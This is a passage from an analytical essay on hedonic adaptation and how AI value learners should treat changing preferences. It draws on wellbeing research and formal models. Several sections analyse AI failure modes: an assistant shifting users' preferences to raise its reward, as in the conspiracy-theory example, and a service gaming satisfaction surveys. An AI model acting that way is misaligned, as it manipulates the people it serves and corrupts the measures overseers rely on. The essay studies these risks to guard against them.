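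*Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) reviewed 30 such studies, whose estimates ranged from 0 to 64 per cent. The average, weighted by sample size, was 36 per cent for wellbeing and 32 per cent for life satisfaction. Estimates are higher for the part of wellbeing that is stable over time. *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence* (Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen, 2026) followed 2,879 Norwegian twins, who rated their lives on a ten-step ladder up to three times between adolescence and early adulthood. About 40 per cent of the variation in their ratings was stable, and genes accounted for 81 per cent of that part. So roughly a third of all the variation was both lasting and genetic, which is about what one would expect if people have different, partly inherited set points.

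Pearce goes further, and is quoted in Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* as saying that no purely environmental improvement can permanently reset the brain's default level of wellbeing. Heritability figures can't support that claim. Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose in many countries as children ate better. Heritability also varies with the population studied. In the Norwegian study, it was 48 per cent in the first round and 26 per cent in the third, perhaps because the twins were older by then. Diener and colleagues also pointed out that set points can change. The twin studies make it plausible that changing people's genes could make them happier, but they don't show that nothing else could.

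A few people already have some of the traits Pearce has in mind. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe a woman in Scotland who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. She had suffered cuts, burns and a broken wrist without using painkillers, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh. Doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. At 70 she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

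She has two relevant genetic differences. One is a common variant of the gene FAAH, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance made by the body. The other is a missing stretch of DNA nearby, in a gene the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son, who inherited the missing stretch but not the variant, feels less pain than most people but more than she does. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) later cut the same stretch out of human cells and found that FAAH became about half as active. Copying the effect with a drug has proved difficult. They report that drugs that block the enzyme had been tested in people but none had reached the clinic, and that one had caused a fatal brain reaction, apparently by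 acting on other targets.

Her case suggests that a person can have a family and an active life with very little distress. But it also shows that distress alerts people to harm. Her hip joint had never hurt, and it had badly degenerated by the time surgeons replaced it. She is also forgetful, often losing a word in the middle of a sentence, and mice with low FAAH activity have memory problems too. Her case isn't direct evidence about adaptation, because nobody measured whether her pleasures fade, and they may fade as quickly as anyone else's.

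### The experience machine and the pill

Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank and believed everything was real. He expected many to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. If they are right to refuse, something matters besides how a life feels.

The experience machine is a problem for hedonists, but not for someone who holds only that feelings are among the things that matter. Removing adaptation also does not require deceiving anyone. A wife who still felt as she did in the first year of marriage would be responding to her real husband. One could even argue that she would be more in touch with reality than if she had adapted, if he deserves as much delight now as he did then. The experience machine is a better objection to delight that no longer depends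 on anything. If she would feel the same whether or not he was kind to her, her happiness would no longer be about him.

In a variant of an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson, a man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him stop caring about all of them and want only to read popular science. He would be happier for the rest of his life, and he would really be reading. If greater happiness is always better for him, he should take the pill. John Rawls objected that such a view turns people into "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a more satisfying one.

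The defect view can avoid this conclusion because removing adaptation is supposed to leave people caring about the same things, though it's uncertain whether it would. Someone who never tired of her first job, her first town or her first boyfriend might not have formed the attachments she has now. The more a treatment for adaptation changes what a person cares about, the more it resembles the pill. Raising the set point is safer, as long as it keeps her preferences in the same order. Pearce would also like to rewrite many human preferences, including the appetite for status, though he calls this optional.

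The pill also shows why a value learner cannot rely on approval after the fact. Once the man has taken it, he will be glad he did and will rate it highly. A learner that could influence its users and measured its success by their later ratings would have reason to offer such pills, so it should also give some weight to what people wanted beforehand.

### Pleasure and contrast

Bastian (2018), in *The Other Side of Happiness*, treats Pearce's project as an extreme form of the common assumption that people should get as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. He thinks people rarely consider what it would mean to succeed. One worry, which Yudkowsky raises, is that pleasures may depend partly on contrast. A hot bath is better after a cold walk, and someone who was always warm might not enjoy baths at all.

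Pearce can reply that differences are enough for contrast, even without suffering. His change leaves the gap between the listener's best and worst periods at 7.75 units. The Scottish patient is happy despite having felt little pain or fear in her life. She is only one person, but her happiness is evidence against the idea that pleasure needs pain as a background.

Deleting adaptation is harder to defend against this worry. To keep the album at 4 units forever in the baseline model, the listener would have to keep comparing it with ordinary music that she might not have heard for years. Perhaps no mind could do that. Wireheading may not be a counterexample, even though it seems to keep working with nothing to contrast it with. When an animal keeps pressing a lever for the stimulation, that is evidence that it wants the stimulation, but not necessarily that it likes it.

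### Evolutionary debunking

The defect view relies on the idea that natural selection gives us no reason to keep adapting. Some philosophers would go further and say that a value's evolutionary origin is a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your grounds for holding it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values to help our ancestors reproduce, which had no particular connection with what is really valuable.

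If an evolutionary origin discredits the taste for novelty, it also discredits the belief that pleasure is good. The evolutionary argument seems to help the defect view when applied to boredom. People prize novelty because restless ancestors did well, so their conviction that a life without boredom would be empty is poor evidence that it would be. But ancestors who enjoyed sugar and sex also did well, and so, presumably, did those who thought enjoyment worth pursuing.

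A defender of pleasure might answer that we know its value directly, by feeling it. Pearce says something similar about pain, that a person with her hand on a hot stove needs no argument to be moved by her agony. This may be right, but Yudkowsky's readers could say they are just as directly aware that playing one video game for ever would be empty. To favour pleasure, the hedonist needs to show that our awareness of pain and pleasure is more trustworthy than other reactions that evolution produced.

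A defender of the defect view could avoid this problem by claiming only that an evolutionary origin is no reason to keep a trait. That claim gives no reason to dismiss pleasure, or to dismiss boredom, which people may have other reasons to value. Dale and Saad also describe Sharon Street's view that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. If what is good for a person also depends on people's attitudes, natural selection cannot have led people away from an independent truth about it. Either way, evolution gives designers no grounds for counting the listener's pleasure while dismissing her boredom.

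## The case for treating adaptation as a changing state

A cook wants to know how hungry her guests are, but she does not need to decide whether hunger is one of their values or a defect. On the changing-state view, a value learner should likewise keep track of how tired the listener is of her album, without deciding whether that tiredness is a value or a defect.

If adaptation is only a changing state, the listener can be glad to move on and the music lover can regret that his favourite piece no longer moves him, without either of them being mistaken. Her gladness is hard to reconcile with the defect view, and his regret is hard to reconcile with the preference view.

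### Preferences over histories

Suppose someone eats an apple every day from Monday to Thursday and an orange on Friday. She may have had the same preference all week, which was for an apple unless she had already eaten apples all week, and then for an orange. Such a preference ranks whole histories, so it put four apples and an orange above five apples on Monday as well as on Friday. A learner that gives each fruit a fixed value will instead infer that she changed her mind, or that she never much liked apples.

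A learner can easily miss such a preference if it asks about only one moment. On Monday, projection bias may lead her to say she will want an apple on Friday. The learner could ask again on later days. It could also ask a more general question. Someone who is wrong about Friday's fruit may still know that she wants to be free to follow her tastes as they change, including whims she cannot explain. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences or reactions to have.

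Whether a preference counts as conditional depends partly on wording. "I like fruit I am not tired of" contains no "if", but it leads to much the same choices as "I like fruit if I am not tired of it". The changing-state view can therefore look just like the preference view when written as a formula, because in both, the value of an apple depends on how many apples came before it. The two views differ when someone can alter the state itself. Suppose a woman has a harmless mouthwash that makes the fifth apple taste as good as the first. On the preference view, she would lose something by using it, because her declining interest in apples is part of what she values. On the defect view, she should be glad of it. On the changing-state view, the learner has to find out whether she would rather use the mouthwash or have an orange.

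### Habit formation in economics

Economists have worked with preferences of this kind since the late 1960s, according to *Optimal Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint* (2020). In the simplest economic models, this year's spending gives a person the same satisfaction whatever she spent last year. In a habit-formation model, her satisfaction also depends on her habit, a running average of her past consumption. The baseline model is a small habit-formation model. Habit-formation models help explain why people change their spending less abruptly than the simpler models predict, since anyone who splurges this year will find next year's ordinary spending disappointing.

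Another line of research, which *Optimal consumption with loss aversion and reference to past spending maximum* (2021) continues, uses the highest level of spending a person has ever reached as the reference point, rather than the average. That would fit the Russian émigrés who seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives, because a past maximum never falls.

*Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* examines the trade-off between seeking variety and keeping up acquired habits. A learner faces this trade-off if it tracks both the satiation level and the moving baseline, as Baucells and Sarin do. Someone who has sushi every Friday may be a little tired of it and still feel deprived if the assistant that orders her dinner replaces it with soup.

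A person whose preferences change with her state can still make a plan and keep to it. *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (Rozen, 2010) sets out conditions on choices under which a person's preferences fit a common type of habit-formation model. Rozen notes that these models are dynamically consistent, which means that a plan she thinks best today will still seem best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, she can know on Monday that she will want an orange on Friday, buy one, and be glad on Friday that she did. This is a good reason to distinguish a change of state from a change of mind.

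Other models address repetition directly. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) models a person whose satisfaction from an action falls the more often she takes it. Her best strategy is usually to rotate among her options in a regular cycle, which for the listener would mean bringing the album back at intervals. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2025) show how to split such preferences, under certain conditions, into the intrinsic value of an option and the effect of having chosen it often. A music service could then store a lasting value for the album and a separate, temporary deduction for recent plays. Neither value indicates whether the listener would like the deduction to be smaller.

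### Adding up felt pleasure

A designer who accepts the changing-state view could have the learner track the listener's baseline, predict how much pleasure she will feel in each period, and choose whatever gives her the largest total. In the baseline model, this approach has a strange result.

Each period, the baseline moves by *a* times the pleasure she feels. Her pleasure in that period is therefore the change in the baseline divided by *a*. When we add up the periods, every baseline in between cancels out, which leaves

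total felt pleasure = (final baseline − first baseline) / *a*

When she first played the album for four periods, she felt 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units, a total of 7.5. Her baseline rose by 3.75, from 4 to 7.75, and dividing that rise by 0.5 also gives 7.5.

Her baseline can never rise above 8, the value of the album, so the total cannot exceed 8 even if she plays it for the rest of her life. She gets 6 of those 8 units in the first two periods. Once she expects the album, having it counts for almost nothing. If she goes back to ordinary music for good, her baseline returns to 4 and the total returns to zero, because her disappointment exactly cancels her earlier pleasure. A learner that maximised this total over a long life would score giving her the album for ten years and then taking it away the same as never letting her hear it.

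The same arithmetic applies to misfortunes. If her circumstances dropped permanently from 4 to 0, she would lose at most 8 units, nearly all of them in the first few periods. A ten-year prison sentence would be barely worse than a one-year one, and in either case the joy of release would eventually offset the loss.

Frederick and Loewenstein's suggested correction, a constant for the pleasantness that a familiar good still has, removes the absurdity. If the album goes on giving the listener 1 unit per period however well she knows it, fifty periods add 50 to the total. But the constant then accounts for most of the album's long-run value, so the designer needs a way to set it. If it represents only the listener's remaining pleasure, the designer might be able to measure it. If it also represents what the album is worth to her apart from her pleasure, even a perfect model of her feelings will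 not be enough to set it. A learner could therefore track her state correctly and predict what she will feel, and its designer would still have to decide what it should maximise.

### Meta-preferences as a test

A learner that treats adaptation as a changing state can decide how to respond by considering what people want their reactions to be. The listener does not mind that she enjoys her album less than she used to, so her service can offer her something else. The music lover wants to keep enjoying his favourite piece, so his service might play it less often or find him a performance he has not heard. A man who has just moved next to a railway line would like to get used to the trains as fast as possible. All three are adapting, but the learner should respond differently to each of them.

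In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Voorhoeve distinguishes between a person's limited preferences, which rank situations while her tastes and values stay as they are, and her extended preferences, which also rank situations in which her tastes and values are different. Two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent have identical limited preferences about food. If one of them would gladly exchange his taste for fine dining for a taste for music and the other would not, their extended preferences differ, but a learner that observed them only in restaurants would not detect the difference.

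The distinction explains why many changes of taste are harmless. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans a birthday dinner at her favourite fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. Her extended preferences have not changed, because she always wanted whichever dinner would please her more, so she should have the steak. Much ordinary adaptation is like this, and the changing-state view works well for it.

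Voorhoeve also argues that people have an important interest in which preferences they have. Someone indifferent to their own values could have no real commitments, because being committed to a cause includes wanting to go on caring about it. Loving a partner likewise includes taking steps to keep that love alive. On Voorhoeve's account, the wife's wish that she were still as deeply in love as before is therefore part of loving her husband.

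People can also want their preferences to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, and he expects his preferences to gradually match hers if he spends more time with her. An assistant that protected his current tastes from Gail's influence would hinder the change he wants.

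### When meta-preferences adapt too

The test works well as long as meta-preferences stay the same, but they may adapt too. Suppose the music lover does nothing about his fading pleasure. Five years later, music is a pleasant background to his cooking, and he wonders why he ever made such a fuss about it. If the learner had asked him at the start, he would have called the fading a loss, but now he will say it was part of growing up.

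Pettigrew describes a person who will regret either choice. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and the novel will meet her old standards but not her new ones, so she will wish she had not bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had. Her standards behave much like a baseline, but she also uses them to judge whether the change was worth making.

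Voorhoeve uses a career choice to show how hard it is to escape this problem. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's preferences, and become a successful banker. On a scale from 0 for the worst life he can imagine to 1 for the best, he rates his present life at 0.8 and life as a contented banker at 0.3. Once he was a banker, he would rate that life at 1. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, business school is an improvement from 0.8 to 1, but we ignore his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, we would have to consider him badly off as a banker even though he was delighted with his life.

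Averaging over time does not solve the problem. If Paul had an artist's preferences for thirty years and a banker's for the next ten, a time-weighted average would imply that evening classes in art appreciation make him better off, even though he now sees no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that we should consider measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values recognise, such as health, friendship and success in one's main projects, together with the means to develop the tastes one wants. A learner could use such a list to notice that Paul has lost touch with his friends, but the list would not settle whether he should become a banker.

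The learner cannot avoid the problem by asking people to imagine themselves in another state, either. Someone may predict that she would still be happy in a tent after getting used to expensive hotels, but she may be wrong. Her actual answer after a year of expensive hotels would come from a future version of her, and it may depend on whether she paid for them with lottery winnings or spent the year travelling for a job she hated. If the learner also arranges her travel, it can affect which of those versions comes about.

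### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model of this situation. They started from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and one reward function *R*. A Dynamic Reward MDP has a whole family of reward functions:

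⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩

Here θ, a member of the set Θ, is the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. The transition function gives both the next θ and the next state of the world, so the AI's actions can change how she evaluates things. Each reward function can also evaluate actions that the AI takes when she is in a different cognitive state. A sober person, for example, can have firm views about what her assistant should let her order when she is drunk.

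Carroll and colleagues leave open what counts as a change in the reward function. They think satiation generally should not count, because a person who turns down a second breakfast has not changed her preferences about breakfast. This is close to the changing-state view. But they add that factors like satiation are very hard to separate from preferences, so in practice a learner may have to treat some of them as changes in reward.

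They call a Dynamic Reward MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing more. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The table adds up the scores he would give at each step.

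| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, an AI that maximises this total will make Bob a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at first. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than she could ever give without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

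A defender of the total could reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up well-being over time and compare the scores of Bob's different selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender might then say that if Bob had dreaded the change, he would have given it a much lower score than −100. But if the first Bob may lower his score to get his way, the second may raise his in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

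We cannot tell from the mathematics which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues describe another case with exactly the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think it should nudge Diana, so no rule based only on the numbers can satisfy them in both cases. Adaptation raises the same problem, because someone who learns to like olives could produce the same data as someone who learns to need three spoonfuls of sugar in her tea.

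### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI might pursue when a person's reward function can change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by moving her into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI may change her however it likes |
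| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds her to her first preferences and may make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI cannot aim at any better development, and may still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
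| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | The AI misses long-term costs, such as the distrust that clickbait creates |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could come to have | The AI may be able to do nothing, because one possible self objects |

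The initial objective is not safe, even though it gives the AI nothing to gain by making the person easier to please. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every further step at −10.

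ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the AI's policy to score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The AI must then pick a passing policy that can't be improved for one of the person's possible selves without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. The AI does nothing for Diana, because her tired self objects to being nudged.

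The changing-state view includes θ in the state and uses one reward function that depends on it, but Carroll and colleagues found that this leaves the choice of objective open. If the person's present self judges each moment, the designer has implicitly chosen the real-time objective. Otherwise, the designer still has to specify how the reward depends on θ. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an AI can pursue any ranking of whole histories if its state includes a record of everything that has happened. So a learner could pursue the fruit eater's ranking, but someone would first have to work out which ranking was right.

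### One adaptation case

Three of these objectives conflict even without manipulation. In the earlier example, the music service will play the listener three records worth 4, 6 and 8, once each. Her baseline starts at 4, and *a* is 0.5. We can treat her baseline as θ and score each record as its worth minus the relevant baseline.

| Order | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 | −1.5 |
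| 8, 6, 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The real-time scores are the totals of felt pleasure from the earlier example, and they are higher when the best record comes last. The initial objective scores every record against her starting baseline of 4, so the order makes no difference. The final objective scores every record against her baseline after the last one, which is 6.5 if the records improve and 5 if they get worse. A higher baseline lowers the score for the whole session, so the final objective gives a higher score when the best record comes first.

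These differences arise because the objectives change which baseline applies. Her selves don't disagree, since any fixed version of her would subtract the same amount from every record and be indifferent to the order.

They would also make the service behave oddly if it could choose the records. Under the initial objective, it would credit the album with 4 units on the fiftieth play, when she feels almost nothing. Under the final objective, if it could choose a record worth 4 or 8 in each of three periods, it would play 8, 8 and then 4, which scores 3.5, rather than 8 every time, which scores 1.5. If people judged their past this way, a service that measured its success with a survey could raise its score by playing something dull just before the survey.

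### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of the argument in his book, Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values. He says the present self decides for the whole group and must give some weight to future selves because they will live with the results. It may also owe some weight to past selves if their sacrifices put it where it is now, and it may be allowed to favour its own values a little.

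Voorhoeve's figures for Paul illustrate this. If he stays an artist, his present and future selves both rate the outcome at 0.8. If he becomes a banker, his present self rates it at 0.3 and his future self at 1. If both selves get equal weight, banking scores 0.65, so he should stay an artist. Banking scores higher only if his present self gets less than about 29 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew says his argument does not determine exact weights, so people in Paul's position could reasonably choose differently.

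This flexibility is a bigger problem for a value learner than for Paul, who is deciding about his own life and doesn't need anyone else to approve his weights. A learner would be setting weights for someone else. If it gave future selves a lot of weight, it would have the same incentive to change people as a learner that relied on their later ratings. Equal weights also make sense only if 0.8 from an artist means the same as 0.8 from a banker, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter of the book to whether we can compare selves in this way.

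### Work since 2025

Personalisation does not remove the difficulty. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant may treat its best estimate of the user's current preferences as a fixed target.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being within a set of constraints they call meta-preferences. Unlike the meta-preferences discussed so far in this section, these are rules for the system and need not be wishes the person has about herself. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how a period went, judging by the preferences she has at the end of it. This has the same weakness as the final objective, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would be perfectly satisfied. Their other constraints could exclude his case, including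 a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their set of constraints is not the only reasonable one.

Serious judgements can also shift quickly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time, changing them more often when the choice was hard.

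These were judgements about strangers, so they are not evidence that people adapt to their own circumstances. But they show how hard it is to decide which changes a learner should follow. Some participants considered fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. But a participant who stops considering how much a patient used to drink may have decided it should not matter, or may just be tired of the survey, and her choices could be the same either way.

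## Whether feelings fade or only the reports of them

The preference, defect and changing-state views differ on what a learner should do when a feeling fades, but all three rest on the assumption that it does fade. Nobody can observe that directly. Psychologists and economists mostly ask people to rate their happiness or satisfaction with life, often from 0 to 10, and track how the ratings change after a wedding, a job loss or a lottery win. If a rating rises and then returns to its old level, the feeling may have worn off. Or the person may still feel better than before but now give the same feeling a lower rating.

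### Lottery winners and accident victims

For *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. They all rated their happiness and their enjoyment of everyday pleasures, such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke, from 0 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| | Winners | Controls | Accident victims |
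|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Happiness in the past | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Everyday pleasures | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

Diener and colleagues calculated that the accident victims in this study were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly three quarters of the controls were happier than the average victim. The popular version of the study, in which the winners were no happier than anyone else and the victims were no less happy, is therefore wrong about the victims.

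Brickman and colleagues acknowledged that the accident victims gave adaptation theory less support than the winners did, but added that the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale and that they seemed less unhappy than one might have expected. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) suggests that this remark may have started the confusion. Diener and colleagues point out that when people turn out happier than others expected, we learn more about the others' forecasts than about adaptation.

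The claim about the winners is based on too few people. The winners scored 0.18 points above the controls, but with 22 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, assuming the spread implied by Diener and colleagues' figure. The winners may have been slightly less happy than the controls, or almost as far above them in happiness as the victims were below.

Brickman and colleagues also interviewed each person once, so they had no record of how happy the winners had been before they won. A learner would repeat this mistake if it compared a lottery winner's ratings with those of its other users. The winner might have been less happy than they were before he won, and become much happier since, yet give ratings no higher than theirs. The learner would then wrongly infer that the money had no effect on his happiness.

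### Following the same people for years

Panel studies allow a better test of set-point theory because researchers question the same people year after year. They can compare a widow's ratings with the ones she gave while her husband was alive.

Richard Lucas and colleagues used large panels, mainly a German one, to track life satisfaction before and after major events. The table is based on Diener and colleagues' review of this work and, for the timing of marriage, on the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*.

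| Event | Average course of life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Peaks around the wedding and returns to its earlier level within a couple of years |
| Death of a spouse | Falls steeply, then recovers over about eight years, though not quite completely |
| Divorce | Shows a lasting change |
| Layoff | Shows a lasting change |
| Complete disability | Ends up 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level, with very little recovery |

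The last figure is for people whom officials had certified as 100 per cent disabled. The study followed participants for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. On a bell curve, a drop of 1.20 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to a point where only about one person in nine scores lower.

Researchers disagree on some rows. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) could not reject complete adaptation to divorce or layoff, even though they too used German panel data. This doesn't show that people adapt completely, since a lasting effect could be too small for the data to reveal. The same researchers found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. Unemployment can continue long after a layoff, so a man who soon finds another job has less to adapt to than one who doesn't. But Diener and colleagues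 report that unemployment seems to do lasting harm even to people who have gone back to work, and they could not explain why.

Clark and colleagues also found that people's satisfaction starts to change before an event. A bride's rating a month before the wedding is probably already above her usual level, so a learner that used it as her baseline would underestimate how much marriage raised her satisfaction.

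Annual surveys may group people who lost their jobs last week with people who lost them eleven months ago, which blurs both the initial drop in well-being and the recovery. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) compared events dated to within twelve months with events dated to within three. The more precise dates showed adaptation more clearly, particularly to bad events.

More recent evidence also suggests that the effects of events weaken with time. *Navigating life's twists and turns*, published in January 2025, found that the characteristics of life events were less closely associated with well-being when the events were further in the past. The study can't show how much of this is adaptation, because it was cross-sectional and compared people with distant events to different people with recent ones. Those with distant events may also have remembered mainly the ones that turned out to matter.

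### What an average can hide

Few people's happiness after marriage follows the average course. Suppose half the people who marry become permanently one point happier and the other half permanently one point less happy. The average will show no lasting change, and a researcher may conclude that people adapt to marriage even though none of them has.

Diener and colleagues report something similar in the German panel. Many years later, the people who had reacted most positively to marrying tended to be more satisfied than they were before, while others had become less satisfied and stayed that way. These changes varied from person to person almost as much as people's initial satisfaction. People who were less satisfied before they married tended to gain more, perhaps because more satisfied people already had plenty of support from friends and family.

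Most people's average satisfaction is fairly stable over longer periods. Fujita and Diener compared the first and last five years of a 17-year stretch of the panel. Average satisfaction had changed significantly for about a quarter of the participants, and by around two standard deviations or more for 9 per cent. The stability of the other three quarters is roughly what set-point theory would predict.

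A learner should therefore use the average course of adaptation only as a first guess about a new user. If it assumed that everyone's pleasure in marriage ends after two years, it would wrongly predict a decline for some happy couples and advise some miserable ones to wait.

### Feeling good and being satisfied

Psychologists distinguish affective well-being (how often and how strongly people feel good or bad) from cognitive well-being (how people judge their lives to be going). Most of the panel results concern judgements, so they are only indirect evidence about hedonic adaptation.

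Emotions and life satisfaction can diverge after the same event. Diener and colleagues cite a study by Silver in which people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. This is compatible with the lasting fall in life satisfaction among people who become disabled, because someone may enjoy most days and still correctly judge that their life has become harder.

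*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 313 samples and 65,911 people. The events included marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth and unemployment. Most had stronger and more consistent effects on cognitive well-being than on affective well-being. According to Buecker et al. (2023), the same meta-analysis shows that major events affect people's judgements for longer than they affect their feelings. The size of an effect did not depend simply on whether people consider the event desirable, so a learner cannot rely on the effects of good events fading and those of bad events lasting.

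A lottery study much larger than Brickman's shows the same division. In 2016, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor in prizes drawn between 1994 and 2011. The researchers could compare large-prize winners with players who had won little or nothing, which reduced the risk that other differences between richer and poorer people explained the results. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that the large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and that the difference remained ten years after the win. They still had much of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They were far more content with their finances, but no more so with their health or their friends and family.

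The winners also described themselves as slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. The money may have had no lasting effect on how they felt, or an effect too small for the survey to detect. Lindqvist suggests that people asked about happiness consider how they feel at the moment, while people asked about satisfaction consider whether they have what they can reasonably ask of life.

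A system trained on momentary mood might therefore estimate that the prize did little lasting good, while one trained on life satisfaction would estimate a lasting benefit. A hedonist would want the designers to use mood ratings, but someone who thinks a life goes well when the person gets what she wants might prefer satisfaction ratings. Designers who pick whichever rating is more convenient to collect will have chosen between these theories without noticing.

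### When the scale moves

A person who rates her life has to turn a feeling into a number. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls the way she does this her reporting function. Feelings have no logical upper limit, but the scale stops at 10, so she has to decide what a 10 means.

Suppose a nurse who shares a cramped flat rates her life at 7 out of 10 in a 2020 survey. Her idea of a 10 is a flat of her own. By 2025 she has one, along with a better job, and she feels better. But some of her new colleagues have houses and take long holidays, and a 10 now means a life like theirs, so she rates her life at 7 again.

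This is scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a given score, without a matching change in feeling. Prati and Senik's model of it can be written as

score = (feeling − *k*) / *d*

where we measure her feeling in steps of the 2020 scale, *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has moved, and *d* is how much the scale has stretched. In 2020, *k* is 0 and *d* is 1. If her feeling has since risen to 8.75 and *d* to 1.25, her score is 8.75 / 1.25, which is 7. She would also score 7 if the whole scale had moved up by 1.75 steps without stretching.

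Adaptation would produce the same two scores. In that case the new flat delighted her for a while, her baseline rose, and by 2025 she felt no better than she had in 2020. If *c* is again what she gets and *h* is her baseline, the two explanations are

adaptation: score = report(feeling(*c*, *h*))

recalibration: score = report(feeling(*c*), *h*)

Under adaptation, the higher baseline changes what she feels. Under recalibration, it changes only the number she gives.

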